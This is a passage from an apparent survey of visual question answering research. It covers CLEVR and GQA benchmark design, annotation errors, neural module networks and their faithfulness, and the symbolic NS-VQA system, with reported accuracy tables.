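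A shorter question can have a larger effective size. With the red cube, blue sphere and green cylinder in a row, "What color is the thing left of the sphere?" takes six functions, and none can be removed. Without the relation, the program returns all three colors. If the relation applies to any object instead of only the sphere, the program returns red and blue, because the sphere is left of the cylinder.

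In Johnson and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on questions about an object's attributes fell as effective size increased but showed no clear relation to program length. If accuracy had been plotted against program length, the systems of 2016 would have seemed able to handle long chains of reasoning. Designers who have scene graphs should plot it against effective size instead.

A system can also avoid working out a spatial relation by using an object's position in the picture. For example, it may find "the purple cube in front of the yellow sphere" by looking for a purple cube in the front half of the scene. Johnson and colleagues identified such questions by running each program again with "in front of" and the other relations redefined as halves of the scene. When they kept only the questions whose answers changed, their best model did significantly worse on questions about attributes,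 and no model did better on questions about existence than always giving the most common answer. They concluded that the models had not learned what the spatial relations mean. A blind baseline would not have revealed either shortcut.

### Incomplete checks

To study how uncertain VLMs are about their answers, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-UQBench*, generated 600 new questions from CLEVR scene graphs, 150 each about attributes, existence, counts and relations. Their generator checked for ambiguous questions but missed many. They later audited the questions against the scene graphs and discarded 138, or 23 percent. In 93 of these, the description of an object fitted more than one object. Another 24 had several correct answers, and in 21 the stored answer contradicted the scene.

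All 150 counting questions passed the audit, presumably because a question like "How many red things are there?" does not have to single out one object. Only 56 of the 150 relation questions passed. Without the audit, a VLM would have lost points for picking a different but equally correct object, and the result might have looked like a weakness in spatial reasoning.

A uniqueness check is easy to automate. *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch, 2026) expresses CLEVR's functions as logical rules, and one line rejects any run in which "unique" receives two different objects.

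Scoring needs the same care. Wang and colleagues calculated that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small VLM, would have scored 12.7 percent on their counting questions if the scoring program had only searched each reply for the stored answer. That method fails when a model writes "three" instead of "3". With a program that converts number words to digits, the model scored 98.7 percent.

### What CLEVR revealed in 2016

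Johnson and colleagues tested six methods on CLEVR. The simplest always gave the most common answer for the type of question. The best was a network with attention, which gives more weight to the parts of the picture that matter for the question. Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) reproduced most of these methods and published the exact figures in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*. The table below gives some of these figures as percentages. The human figures come from 5,500 questions, each answered by three workers.

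| | Does it exist? | How many? | What color? | Same color? | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 50.2 | 34.6 | 13.4 | 52.5 | 42.1 |
| Network without the image | 61.8 | 42.5 | 12.2 | 52.5 | 47.0 |
| Network with the image | 68.2 | 47.8 | 22.4 | 53.0 | 54.3 |
| Network with attention | 68.4 | 57.5 | 83.3 | 55.5 | 69.8 |
| People | 96.6 | 86.7 | 95.0 | 98.0 | 92.6 |

The balancing seems to have helped, even though the blind network's 47.0 percent is close to the 48.8 percent that a similar network scored on the VQA dataset. Many CLEVR questions have only two possible answers, so guesses are often right. The blind network did only about 5 points better than always giving the most common answer for each question type, compared with more than 11 points better on the VQA dataset. On color questions it scored 12.2 percent, about what random guessing among eight colors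 would give.

The balancing missed some patterns. On existence questions the blind network scored 61.8 percent, where guessing would score 50. Johnson and colleagues suspected that the length of the descriptions was the cause. A scene is less likely to contain a "large red cube" than a "red cube", so the longer question more often has the answer "no". Equalizing the answers within each family does not prevent this, because descriptions in the same family can vary in length.

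The attention network identified an object's color correctly 83.3 percent of the time, but oddly, it did little better than chance at deciding whether two objects had the same color. In 2016 all the models scored about 50 percent on comparing attributes of any kind. Johnson and colleagues suggested that the attention mechanism could not attend to two objects at once. Their 2017 figures cast some doubt on this. When they kept the attention mechanism and replaced only the simple final layer with a small network of several layers, accuracy on attribute comparisons rose to about 70 percent, so the final layer must have been at least part of the problem.

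The shape of a question's program also affected accuracy. "What color is the cube left of the cylinder behind the sphere?" is a chain, where each step uses the result of the previous one. "What color is the cube that is left of the cylinder and behind the sphere?" is a tree with two branches, and a system has to keep the result of one branch while it works on the other. Both questions contain two spatial relations, but on attribute questions like these, the attention network scored 92 percent on chains and 74 percent on trees. It also scored 93 percent when a question connected two objects by position, but 78 percent when the connection was a shared attribute, such as "the same size as". Without the programs, Johnson and colleagues could not have sorted the questions in these ways, and the attention network's 69.8 percent would have been hard to interpret.

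The CLEVR paper warns that accuracy on CLEVR "is not an end goal in itself". A system built by hand around CLEVR's few shapes and colors might score well and still be useless on photographs, so the paper recommends using CLEVR together with other VQA datasets. Other researchers have adapted its design for questions about hypothetical actions (CLEVR_HYP) and videos of moving objects (CLEVRER). CLEVR also has a version in which cubes and cylinders swap colors between training and test.

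### GQA: generated questions about photographs

Hudson and Manning objected that CLEVR has so few kinds of object that a system can memorize all the combinations. Their dataset, GQA, also has generated questions with functional programs, but its images are 113,018 photographs. Most of its scene graphs come from Visual Genome, where crowd workers had written them in ordinary language. Other crowd workers added about 5,000 new ones for the test set.

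A program cannot easily use free-form descriptions, so Hudson and Manning first corrected typos, merged synonyms and removed rare or vague terms. This left 1,740 kinds of object, 620 attributes and 330 relations. They deleted relations that sounded unnatural, such as a hand "hugging" a bear, and used the marked position of each object to add relations such as "left of".

A CLEVR scene graph lists every object, so if the graph has no sphere, the scene has none. People who annotate photographs leave things out, so when a GQA question depended on an object being absent or the only one of its kind, Hudson and Manning also ran object-detection software set to report even weak signs of the object.

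The GQA generator has 524 question patterns, 274 of them based on human-written questions in the VQA dataset. A pattern's blank for an object can hold a description that mentions other objects, so "the apple" may become "the apple to the left of the white refrigerator". Questions with the answer "no" use a plausible decoy, such as ice cream when a girl is eating cake. The generator excludes decoys that people could confuse with the truth, such as orange for pink. It also excludes questions like "What is on the table?", which often have several good answers. By Hudson and Manning's count, 52 percent of GQA's questions are compositional, compared with 3 percent in VQA v2.

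The generator produced about 22.7 million questions, which Hudson and Manning cut to 1.7 million to balance the answers. They grouped the questions first broadly, such as all questions about color, and then narrowly, such as those about the color of apples. In each group they removed questions with common answers but kept the answers in the same order of frequency. For example, if 100 questions about the color of apples have the answer "red" 70 times, "green" 20 times and "yellow" 10 times, keeping only 30 of the "red" questions makes a guess of "red" correct half the time instead of 70 percent of the time, but red is still the most common answer. Hudson and Manning wanted to preserve such real tendencies. They thought that VQA-CP, with its changed answer frequencies, penalized models, perhaps unfairly, for learning them.

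### Consistency, validity, plausibility and grounding

GQA's programs make it possible to work out which answers follow from which others. If there is a red apple to the left of the white plate, then there is a red fruit to the left of the plate, and the plate is to the right of the apple. Hudson and Manning use this to measure consistency:

consistency = (1/|Q|) · Σ_{q ∈ Q} acc(E_q)

Q is the set of questions that a system answered correctly, E_q is the set of questions whose answers follow from question q and its answer, and acc(E_q) is the share of E_q that the system answered correctly. Suppose a system gets two questions right. If it also gets right three of the four questions that follow from the first and one of the two that follow from the second, its consistency is (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or 62.5 percent.

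An answer is valid if it is the right kind, such as a color for a color question. It is plausible if it occurs at least once in the dataset with the question's subject, so "red" and "green" are plausible for an apple and "purple" is not. Grounding, which applies only to networks with attention, is the share of attention that falls on the part of the picture that the question or answer is about. Hudson and Manning also compare the overall frequencies of a system's answers with those of the correct answers.

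Their first results, in percent, included those of MAC, their own earlier network, which applies attention in several successive steps:

| | Most common answer per narrow group | Network without the image | MAC | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 31.3 | 41.1 | 54.1 | 89.3 |
| Accuracy on open questions | 17.0 | 22.7 | 38.9 | 87.4 |
| Consistency | 54.3 | 68.7 | 81.6 | 98.4 |
| Validity | 84.4 | 96.4 | 96.2 | 98.9 |
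| Plausibility | 84.4 | 87.3 | 84.5 | 97.2 |

MAC, the best model tested on GQA, scored 35 points below people. The winner of the 2017 VQA challenge scored 49.7 percent. On open questions, which do not offer a choice of answers, the blind network scored only 22.7 percent, so guessing without the image worked much less often than on the VQA dataset.

Consistency is the most informative of the additional measures because it can rank systems in the opposite order from accuracy. In *Neuro-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, Amizadeh, Palangi and colleagues (2020) compared LXMERT, a network pretrained on many images with text, with a system that applied fixed logical rules to the output of a recognition network. LXMERT was more accurate, at 61.1 percent against 51.9, but the logical system was more consistent, at 88.4 percent against 84.5. The logical system had the advantage of receiving each question's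 correct program. Consistency checks start only from questions the system answered correctly, so a system that mistakes a red apple for a green one and repeats the mistake in every related question loses accuracy but not consistency.

Validity and plausibility scores are weak evidence of visual ability. The blind network scored slightly higher than MAC on both, because a model can learn that apples can be red without seeing the image. These metrics are useful mainly for detecting serious problems, which would produce low scores.

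Grounding scores depend heavily on how a network divides up the picture. MAC scored 82.2 percent with image features for separate objects, but the score was only 43 percent in Hudson and Manning's tests with features for the squares of a grid. They saw this as evidence that the measure works, since object features let a network focus more precisely. However, a difference in grounding scores between two networks may also come from their image features rather than from what they base their answers on.

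### What annotation errors cost

An error in a GQA scene graph can put a wrong answer in the answer key. Amizadeh and colleagues gave their logical system GQA's scene graphs and programs in place of the photographs and questions, and it answered 96 percent of the validation questions correctly. Almost all the failures they inspected involved an error in the graph or the program. They concluded that GQA is difficult mainly because of perception, since simple logic is enough once the scene graph is right. CLEVR is nearly the reverse, since recognition is easy there and the difficulty is in the questions.

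More than 4 percent of GQA's answers could be wrong, because the answers came from the same graphs that the logical system received. If an annotator recorded a brown table as red, the system's answer would match the answer key and the error would go unnoticed.

To find such errors, somebody has to look at the photographs. Luo, Sampat and colleagues (2021), in *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'*, did this for 600 questions and found the following problems:

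| Problem | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| The stored answer is wrong | 6.7% |
| The question could be about any of several objects | 5.8% |
| The object is not clearly visible in the picture | 4.3% |
| A synonym or a more general word would also be correct | 9.1% |
| People could reasonably give different answers | 7.0% |
| The singular or plural would also be correct | 1.0% |

About a third of the questions have a problem, assuming no question appears twice in this count. In roughly half of these cases, the question or the answer key is at fault. In the others, the question may be fine, but GQA stores only one answer per question, while the VQA dataset stores ten. *Object-Centric Diagnosis of Visual Reasoning* (2020) gives examples of both. One question asks about the position of a napkin in a picture with several napkins, only one of which is in the scene graph. Another has the stored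 answer "boy", so a system that answers "child" gets no credit.

Luo and colleagues used dictionaries and language models to list acceptable alternatives for each stored answer. Accepting these alternatives raised LXMERT's score on GQA from 60.1 to 64.6 percent. On VQA v2, which already accepts several answers, the gain was less than a point. Training LXMERT to accept the alternatives too raised its GQA score under the lenient scoring to 65.2 percent but lowered its score under GQA's own rule to 59.0. Developers who looked only at the official score would have rejected this change. The lenient scores may be slightly too generous, though, because the lists don't take the picture into account. For example, "woman" is accepted in place of "women" even when the picture shows three women.

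Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs*, measured the effect of annotation errors in a different way. Whereas Goyal and colleagues had changed the picture for VQA v2, Bitton and colleagues kept the picture and changed one element of the question, so that "Is there a fence near the puddle?" might become "Is there a wall near the puddle?" They used the scene graph to make sure the answer changed too, and produced altered versions of about 29,000 validation questions without new annotation.

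| | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| MAC | 64.9% | 51.5% |
| LXMERT | 83.9% | 67.2% |
| People (on a sample) | 76.6% | 72.3% |

People scored about 4 points lower on the altered questions, and Bitton and colleagues attribute nearly all of that drop to objects that appear in the picture but not the scene graph, or the reverse. If the annotator missed a wall, the recorded answer to the altered question about the puddle is "no", and a person who sees the wall and answers "yes" is marked wrong. The models dropped 13 and 17 points, so annotation errors explain only a small part of their decline. LXMERT was also inconsistent across versions of the same question. When each question had five altered versions, it answered the original and all five correctly in only 46 percent of cases.

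After Bitton and colleagues added 80,000 altered questions to the training data, MAC scored 68.4 percent on the altered test questions and LXMERT scored 77.2 percent. Some of this may be real improvement, but Brown and colleagues' experiment with VSI-Bench showed that extra training on a test's own templates can teach a model the templates' regularities. Testing the retrained models without the images would have helped to distinguish real improvement from learned regularities.

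On the original questions, LXMERT scored 7 points higher than people. A network from 2019 probably could not recognize the contents of a photograph better than a person can. But LXMERT had trained on GQA, so it could learn which words the annotators preferred and which objects they tended to leave out, while the people had only the picture. Once a system scores higher than people on generated questions about photographs, further gains may only mean that it predicts the annotators better.

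## Building a network for each question: neural module networks

The attention network that scored 69.8 percent on CLEVR applied the same layers in the same order to every question, whether it was about one object's color or a comparison of two groups. A year before CLEVR appeared, *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) had proposed a system that instead assembles a new network for each question from small trained networks called modules.

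Neural module networks rely on the fact that questions share parts. "Where is the dog?" and "What color is the dog?" both require finding a dog, and "Where is the cat?" requires naming a place, as the first question does. A system with one module for finding dogs and another for naming places can reuse each in many questions, including ones that were not in its training data.

Most of the modules exchange attentions. An attention is a grid of numbers, one for each region of the image, with high numbers marking the regions that matter. There are five types of module:

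| Module | Input | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| attend | image | attention | attend[red] marks the red regions |
| re-attend | attention | attention | re-attend[above] moves the marked area upward |
| combine | two attentions | attention | combine[and] keeps what both inputs mark |
| classify | image and attention | answer | classify[color] names the color of the marked region |
| measure | attention | answer | measure[is] decides whether anything is marked |

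The word in square brackets selects a set of weights, so attend[red] and attend[dog] have the same design but different weights. A measure module receives only the grid of numbers, so its output can indicate whether something is there or how many things there are, but not what color they are. The two answer modules output a probability for every possible answer.

To choose the modules, Andreas and colleagues ran each question through the Stanford Parser, a program that identifies the grammatical relations between words. They kept the words closely linked to the question word and dropped words like "the", so "What color is the truck?" became color(truck). Fixed rules then assigned each word a module based on its position in the resulting tree. Words at the bottom became attend modules. A word in the middle became re-attend if it had one input and combine if it had two. The word at the top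 became measure for a yes/no question and classify for any other. The result, called a layout, specifies the modules and how they connect.

### A red shape above a circle

"Is there a red shape above a circle?" comes from SHAPES, a dataset that Andreas and colleagues made from simple pictures of colored shapes on a 3-by-3 grid. Its layout is

`measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))`

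Suppose the picture has a red square at the top center, a green circle in the middle, a blue triangle to the left of the circle, and a red triangle at the bottom right. The modules might then produce the following numbers, which are invented for illustration and run from left to right within each row:

| Module | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| attend[red] | 0.0, 0.9, 0.0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.9 |
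| attend[circle] | 0.0, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.1 |
| re-attend[above] | 0.1, 0.8, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.1 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |
| combine[and] | 0.0, 0.8, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |

Here re-attend[above] moves every number from attend[circle] up one row, and combine[and] takes the smaller of its two inputs in each square of the grid. The red triangle gets a low number because no circle is below it. One high number remains, at the top center, so measure[is] might give "yes" a probability of 0.95. If the circle were a square, attend[circle] would produce no high number, and the answer would be "no".

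Like CLEVR's functions, these modules never move an object: re-attend[above] moves only the marked area.

Andreas and colleagues trained all the modules together on images, questions and correct answers, without programming any of these behaviors. They describe names like "red" as "a notational convenience". A module may learn to detect red things because every question that mentions red uses the same weights, and weights that responded to something else would make many of the answers wrong.

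SHAPES pairs each of its 244 yes/no questions with 64 images, for a total of 15,616 images. The module network answered 90.6 percent correctly. An ordinary network that processed the image and the question together scored 65.3 percent, hardly better than the 63.0 percent from always giving the more common answer. In a second experiment, Andreas and colleagues excluded the longest questions, which need six modules, from the training data. The network still answered 89.7 percent of them correctly, compared with 85.2 percent when training had included them. This is good evidence that modules can work in longer chains than they were trained in. But SHAPES supplies the correct parse of every question, so the experiment did not test whether the network could derive the longer chain from the question itself.

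### Why the system also needed a question encoder

The parser discarded too much of the question. "What is flying?" and "What are flying?" both became what(fly), though the expected answers were "kite" and "kites". Andreas and colleagues therefore added an LSTM that processed the whole question and produced its own probabilities for the answers. The system averaged these with the modules' probabilities. The LSTM also let the system guess sensibly when the image was unclear, for example that a bear is brown.

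Such a guess is a language prior, and priors accounted for much of the accuracy on the VQA dataset. The modules alone scored 42.7 percent, about six points below Antol and colleagues' blind network, even though the modules had the image. With the LSTM, they scored 54.8 percent, about one point above the 53.7 percent of an ordinary network with the image. On SHAPES, their advantage was 25 points.

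Part of the explanation is that questions in the VQA dataset required little composition. Their layouts had at most three levels and four modules, while SHAPES layouts had up to five levels and six modules. (The example above has four levels and five modules.) The VQA questions varied mainly in vocabulary, with 1,995 separate modules such as attend[llama], compared with eight for SHAPES. Andreas and colleagues had kept the VQA layouts simple because simple ones worked best on photographs, so some of the questions were probably deeper than their layouts. Still, Hudson and Manning later estimated that only 3 percent of VQA v2's questions are compositional, which suggests that most were shallow.

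The parser also made mistakes. Among the first 50 training questions, it correctly parsed 80 to 90 percent of those about simple properties but did worse on complicated ones. It reduced "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" to be(people, likely), which leaves out the work day.

### Learning to choose the layout

In *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (2016), Andreas and colleagues let the system choose among several layouts. The parser still supplied the pieces. A noun or verb became a find module (the new name for attend), and a phrase like "in Georgia" became a module for the place with a relation module on top. The system then formed every non-empty subset of these pieces, joined the pieces in each subset with "and", and put one of two answering modules on top. Two pieces give three subsets, and so six candidate layouts.

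A small network scored the candidate layouts, and the system picked one at random, with higher-scoring layouts more likely to be chosen. If the resulting network gave the correct answer a high probability, training made that layout more likely for similar questions. Andreas and colleagues called this a dynamic neural module network.

On the VQA dataset, choosing the layout raised accuracy only from 58.7 to 59.4 percent. The best layouts still joined at most two pieces, so there was little choice to make. The gain was larger on GeoQA, a set of 263 geography questions that the system answers from a database instead of an image. In a version that distinguishes "What cities are in Texas?" from "Are there any cities in Texas?", accuracy rose from 35.7 to 42.9 percent.

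The dynamic network could choose only layouts that the parser's pieces allowed. In *Learning to Reason*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) removed this limit with end-to-end module networks. One LSTM encodes the question, and a second writes out the layout one module at a time, placing each module after those that supply its inputs. For the red shape and the circle, the sequence would be `find`, `find`, `relocate`, `and`, `exist`. Each module takes its inputs from the most recent unused results, so the sequence determines the tree.

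Hu and colleagues also replaced the separate modules for each word with a single find module that uses the same parameters for every word. It receives a weighted average of the vectors for the question's words. If nearly all the weight is on "red", it should find red things.

Training had two stages. First the system imitated "expert" layouts, which Hu and colleagues derived from CLEVR's functional programs by hand-written rules. Then they dropped the expert layouts and used reinforcement learning, which let the system try other layouts and favored those that led to correct answers. The results on CLEVR show how much each stage contributed:

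| System | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|
| Original module network with expert layouts | 72.1% |
| End-to-end network, reinforcement learning only | 69.0% |
| End-to-end network, imitation only | 78.9% |
| End-to-end network, imitation and then reinforcement learning | 83.7% |

Without expert layouts, the network did no better than chance at comparing two objects' attributes. Imitating them fixed this for size, material and shape, but accuracy on comparing colors was still only 52.5 percent. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 82.8 percent. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the network had learned to insert an extra filter before the comparison, which removed attention from parts of the picture with no object in them. The expert layouts were therefore a useful starting point but not the best layouts for these modules.

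### A learned program generator and identical modules

In *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, Johnson and colleagues tried the earlier parser on CLEVR and found it nearly useless. For "The tiny cube has what color?" it fell back on a default layout that included neither the cube nor the color. They replaced it with a program generator, again a pair of LSTMs, which translates the question into a sequence of CLEVR's functions. An executor then builds the network from one module per function and runs it on the image.

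They also gave the modules a common architecture, whereas earlier designers had tailored each type of module to its job. Every module with one input is the same small block of two convolutional layers, and modules with two inputs first merge them into one. All modules take and output a 14-by-14 grid with 128 numbers in each square, so any module can follow any other, and a designer can add a function without designing a new kind of network.

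The two parts are hard to train together. Networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the error. The program generator, however, picks the highest-scoring function at each step. Suppose "left" scores 0.60 and "right" scores 0.40. Raising "right" to 0.41 does not change the program, so the answer and the error stay the same and the calculation yields zero. If "right" overtakes "left", the program changes all at once. In both cases, the executor's error does not show which way to adjust the generator's weights.

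Johnson and colleagues used a method called REINFORCE instead. The generator samples a program *z* for question *q* at random according to its scores, the executor runs it, and the generator's weights move in the direction

(r − b) · ∇ log p(z | q)

The gradient ∇ log p(z | q) is the direction that makes this program more likely. The reward r is 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and b is a running average of past rewards. If the system has been right 70 percent of the time, b is about −0.3. The update then multiplies the gradient by about +0.3 for a program that leads to a correct answer and by about −0.7 for one that leads to a wrong answer, which makes the second program less likely.

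This works poorly from a cold start. The generator has to find the right program before the functions mean anything, while the executor has to learn from programs that may not match the question. Training therefore has three stages:

1. The generator learns from a small set of questions with their correct programs.
2. The generator stays fixed, and the executor learns from all the images, questions and answers, using the programs that the generator predicts.
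3. Both parts train together with REINFORCE, without correct programs.

With all 700,000 correct programs available, Johnson and colleagues could train the two parts separately and skip the third stage. The table compares that version with versions that had far fewer programs:

| Correct programs used | All questions | "How many?" | "Are there fewer?" | "Same color?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 | 96.9% | 92.7% | 99.0% | 98.5% |
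| 18,000 | 95.4% | 90.1% | 97.1% | 97.6% |
| 9,000 | 88.6% | 79.7% | 76.1% | 94.5% |
| People | 92.6% | 86.7% | 87.0% | 98.0% |

CLEVR contains about 450,000 different programs, so 18,000 examples cover at most 4 percent of them. The generator had evidently learned rules for building programs rather than just memorizing examples. CLEVR provides a program with each question, but even 9,000 programs would be hard to get for questions written by people.

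Learning the programs also introduced a weakness with longer questions. When Johnson and colleagues trained the system only on questions with shorter programs, it scored 95.9 percent on short questions and 55.3 percent on long ones. An attention network without modules fell only from 74.2 to 64.3 percent. The generator had learned to write short programs, which often referred to the right objects but left out steps. Training only the generator further, on questions of both lengths and without correct programs, raised accuracy on long questions to 77.8 percent. Module networks had earlier succeeded on long SHAPES questions, where the layout was given, so a chain of modules may extend well to longer questions even when the generator that writes it does not.

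In *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) built a network that runs every module at each step, rather than choosing one, and averages the results with weights that depend on the question. The averages change smoothly with the weights, so ordinary backpropagation works, and the network performs comparably to earlier module networks even without expert layouts. The drawback is the extra computation needed to run every module at every step.

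### Questions that people wrote about CLEVR scenes

CLEVR's questions were generated from programs, so they may favor a system that translates questions back into programs. To check this, Johnson and colleagues collected CLEVR-Humans. Crowd workers saw CLEVR images and wrote questions that would be hard for a smart robot, using only questions whose answers also appear in CLEVR. Three other workers tried each question, and the researchers dropped any question that most of the three got wrong. This left 32,164 questions, one per image, of which 7,145 are for testing.

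| | Trained on CLEVR only | After further training on human questions |
|---|---|---|
| Network without the image | 27.5% | 36.5% |
| Attention network | 50.4% | 57.6% |
| Program generator and modules | 54.0% | 66.6% |

The module system had scored over 95 percent on CLEVR, so the change of wording lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points, though the images were of the same kind. Further training changed only the program generator, which learned to connect new words to existing modules, such as "box" to the module for cubes. With this training, the system gained almost 13 points, more than the other systems did.

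Some human questions require operations that CLEVR's functions don't provide, however the questions are worded. "What color is the object with a unique shape?" requires counting the objects of each shape, and no CLEVR function does that. Johnson and colleagues suggest adding loops and if-then steps, but they consider learning such programs with little supervision an unsolved problem. Designers who generate questions from a fixed list of functions can expect the same gap, and they can measure it fairly cheaply by collecting a few thousand human questions about the same images.

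### Whether a module does what its name says

Module networks were meant to give answers that people could check step by step. If the system wrongly says that there is no red shape above a circle, a person can look at each module's attention to see whether it missed the circle or the red shape. This only works if the modules do what their names describe, and training on answers does not ensure that. Hu and colleagues had noticed an example in their end-to-end network. In a question about something to the right of a metallic red thing, the module for finding the red thing also took in the word "right". They suggested that it was narrowing its search to the left half of the picture, where an object with something to its right is more likely to be.

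The identical modules made checking harder, because people can't interpret a grid with 128 numbers per square as a picture. Johnson and colleagues visualized which parts of the image most affected the answer, found that these parts changed sensibly when "left" was swapped for "right", and concluded that the modules performed their intended functions. In *Transparency by Design*, Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018) objected that this kind of visualization is unreliable for the intermediate steps. When they changed a later module from identifying color to identifying size, the visualization of an earlier module also changed, even though that module had done the same thing both times.

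When the task is to pick out objects, their own modules pass on a single number per square, as in the original design. The "and" and "or" modules are not learned. They take the smaller and the larger number, respectively. With Johnson and colleagues' program generator, the network scored 98.7 percent on CLEVR.

Mascharka and colleagues then measured how often the center of each attended region fell on a correct object. Recall, the share of correct objects that the modules found, was 0.86. Precision, the share of attended regions that were correct, was 0.41, mostly because of faint attention on the empty background. Training had not discouraged this because later modules could ignore the background. Adding a small penalty on attention and using a finer 28-by-28 grid raised precision to 0.98 and recall to 0.99. These changes made the model more transparent without reducing its accuracy on CLEVR,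 which rose to 99.1 percent. A module's name could still be misleading. In a version trained on scenes without cyan cubes, the module for attending to cubes overlooked a cyan cube.

The result was much worse on photographs. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) used NLVR2, where a system decides whether a sentence about two photographs is true. For "All the dogs are black", the program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs, and compares the numbers. In one such case, the basic module network correctly answered "false", but its find module had missed one of the dogs. The module had merged finding dogs with filtering by color.

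To measure how common this was, they had experts draw the correct boxes for every step of 536 examples. They gave the network the correct programs, so parsing mistakes would not count against the modules. A box counted as correct if the module gave it a probability above 0.5 and it sufficiently overlapped a box the experts had drawn. From the precision P and recall R they calculated F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high, and averaged it over the examples. A perfect network could have reached only 0.89, because the software that proposed the boxes missed some objects.

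| Network | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, without modules | 71.7% | none |
| Modules with a flexible count module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Count module that adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Count module with few adjustable weights | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with find and filter trained in advance | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with unneeded words also hidden | 68.7% | 0.47 |

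The most accurate module network was almost as accurate as LXMERT, but its modules hardly ever performed the operations they were named for, which could not have been detected from accuracy alone.

The remedies in the table address the causes of these failures. The flexible count module had access to the image features, so it could find and filter the dogs itself, and training did little to make the modules below it learn these steps. Adding up the boxes' probabilities prevents this but handles uncertainty badly, since 20 boxes with a probability of 5 percent each count as one object. The version with fewer than 300 adjustable weights ignores overlapping and improbable boxes and still has no access to the image features. Symbolic executors, which run ordinary code on a list of recognized objects, take this restriction further.

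Pretraining used GQA's questions and Visual Genome's object boxes to train the find and filter modules directly on their tasks. Hiding words addresses a different problem. LXMERT represents each word in the context of its sentence, so its vector for "car" in "red car" may encode that the car is red. A find module that receives only "car" can then select just the red cars, leaving the filter with nothing to do. In one example, the module for llamas selected none of the llamas in a photograph, apparently because the sentence was about llamas eating and these were not eating. It found them when the other words were hidden.

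Subramanian and colleagues found that more faithful modules did not cope better with new kinds of questions about photographs. They tested three versions of the network on longer programs and on new combinations of modules, and the least faithful tended to do best. Even the most faithful version scored only 0.47 for faithfulness, so this does not rule out that truly faithful modules would generalize better. In a similar network that answered questions about text, more faithful modules did help. The researchers trained it on questions about maxima and "greater than" and tested it on minima and "less than". Supervising the modules' outputs raised its F1 score for answers from 32.3 to 78.3.

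Modules fail to specialize in much simpler settings too. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) analyzes small linear networks mathematically. In one of its datasets, each of eight objects has three two-way features, such as large or small, and its own identifying number. A network that learns from the features needs only three suitably different examples to handle all eight objects, while one that relies on the numbers has to see every object. Jarvis and colleagues prove that, in this family of datasets, modules learn to rely purely on the features only when the division into modules exactly separates the features from everything else.

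*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) calls the general problem a reasoning shortcut, in which a system reaches correct answers through concepts that do not mean what the designer intended. In many tasks, correct answers alone are not enough to rule this out. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) found a related fault in current VLMs that include visual evidence in their written reasoning. The models largely ignored this evidence when reaching their answers.

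Some recent systems avoid training modules on final answers. *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) counts VisProg and ViperGPT among the successors of module networks. In both, a language model writes the program, and each step calls ordinary code or a vision model already trained for that task, so a person can trace an error to a step. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) reports that most of VisProg's errors come from the vision models and few from the programs. Asked whether there was a laptop or a chair made of plastic, VisProg correctly divided the question into one about the laptop and one about the chair, but it answered "no" because the vision model gave a probability of 0.69 that the plastic laptop was not plastic.

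## Running programs on symbols

A module network learns its reasoning steps, so a module named "count" may do more than count. *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced NS-VQA, a system that carries out those steps in ordinary Python code instead. One set of neural networks turns the image into a table of objects, another turns the question into a program, and the Python code runs the program on the table.

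### NS-VQA

The scene parser begins with Mask R-CNN, a widely used network for outlining objects. It proposes regions of the image that may contain an object and predicts the color, material, size and shape of each. NS-VQA drops any region with a score below 0.9. A second network receives each remaining region and the whole image, and estimates the object's 3D position. Yi and colleagues trained both networks on 4,000 generated CLEVR scenes for which they had every object's outline, attributes and position.

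The question parser is a pair of LSTMs, like Johnson and colleagues' program generator. It first learns from a few questions with correct programs, then trains on the other questions with REINFORCE, which rewards programs that lead to the right answer. The executor has one Python function for each CLEVR function. If a function receives the wrong kind of input, such as a number instead of an object, the system picks an answer at random.

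NS-VQA scored 74.4 percent on CLEVR with 90 annotated programs, one from each question family, 89.5 percent with 180, and 99.8 percent with 270. Johnson and colleagues' module network had needed 9,000 programs to reach 88.6 percent. One likely reason is that NS-VQA's Python functions work from the start, so a correct program earns its reward immediately, whereas the module network had to learn its functions too. After training on 500 annotated programs, NS-VQA's parser produced the intended program for 88 percent of questions. The module network's generator did so for only about half after training on 9,000, and it tended to write long, wrong programs that happened to give the correct answer.

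The small number of programs somewhat understates the labeling required, because the system also needed 4,000 fully labeled scenes, which the module network did not. For photographs, people would have to supply those labels.

NS-VQA's weaknesses are easy to locate. On the version of CLEVR in which cubes and cylinders swap colors after training, its accuracy fell from 99.8 to 63.9 percent, below the 68.7 percent of an ordinary attention network. Yi and colleagues traced the fault to the scene parser, which had learned to tell shapes apart by color. When they gave the shape network grayscale images, accuracy on the swapped colors rose to 98.4 percent with no change to the question parser or executor.

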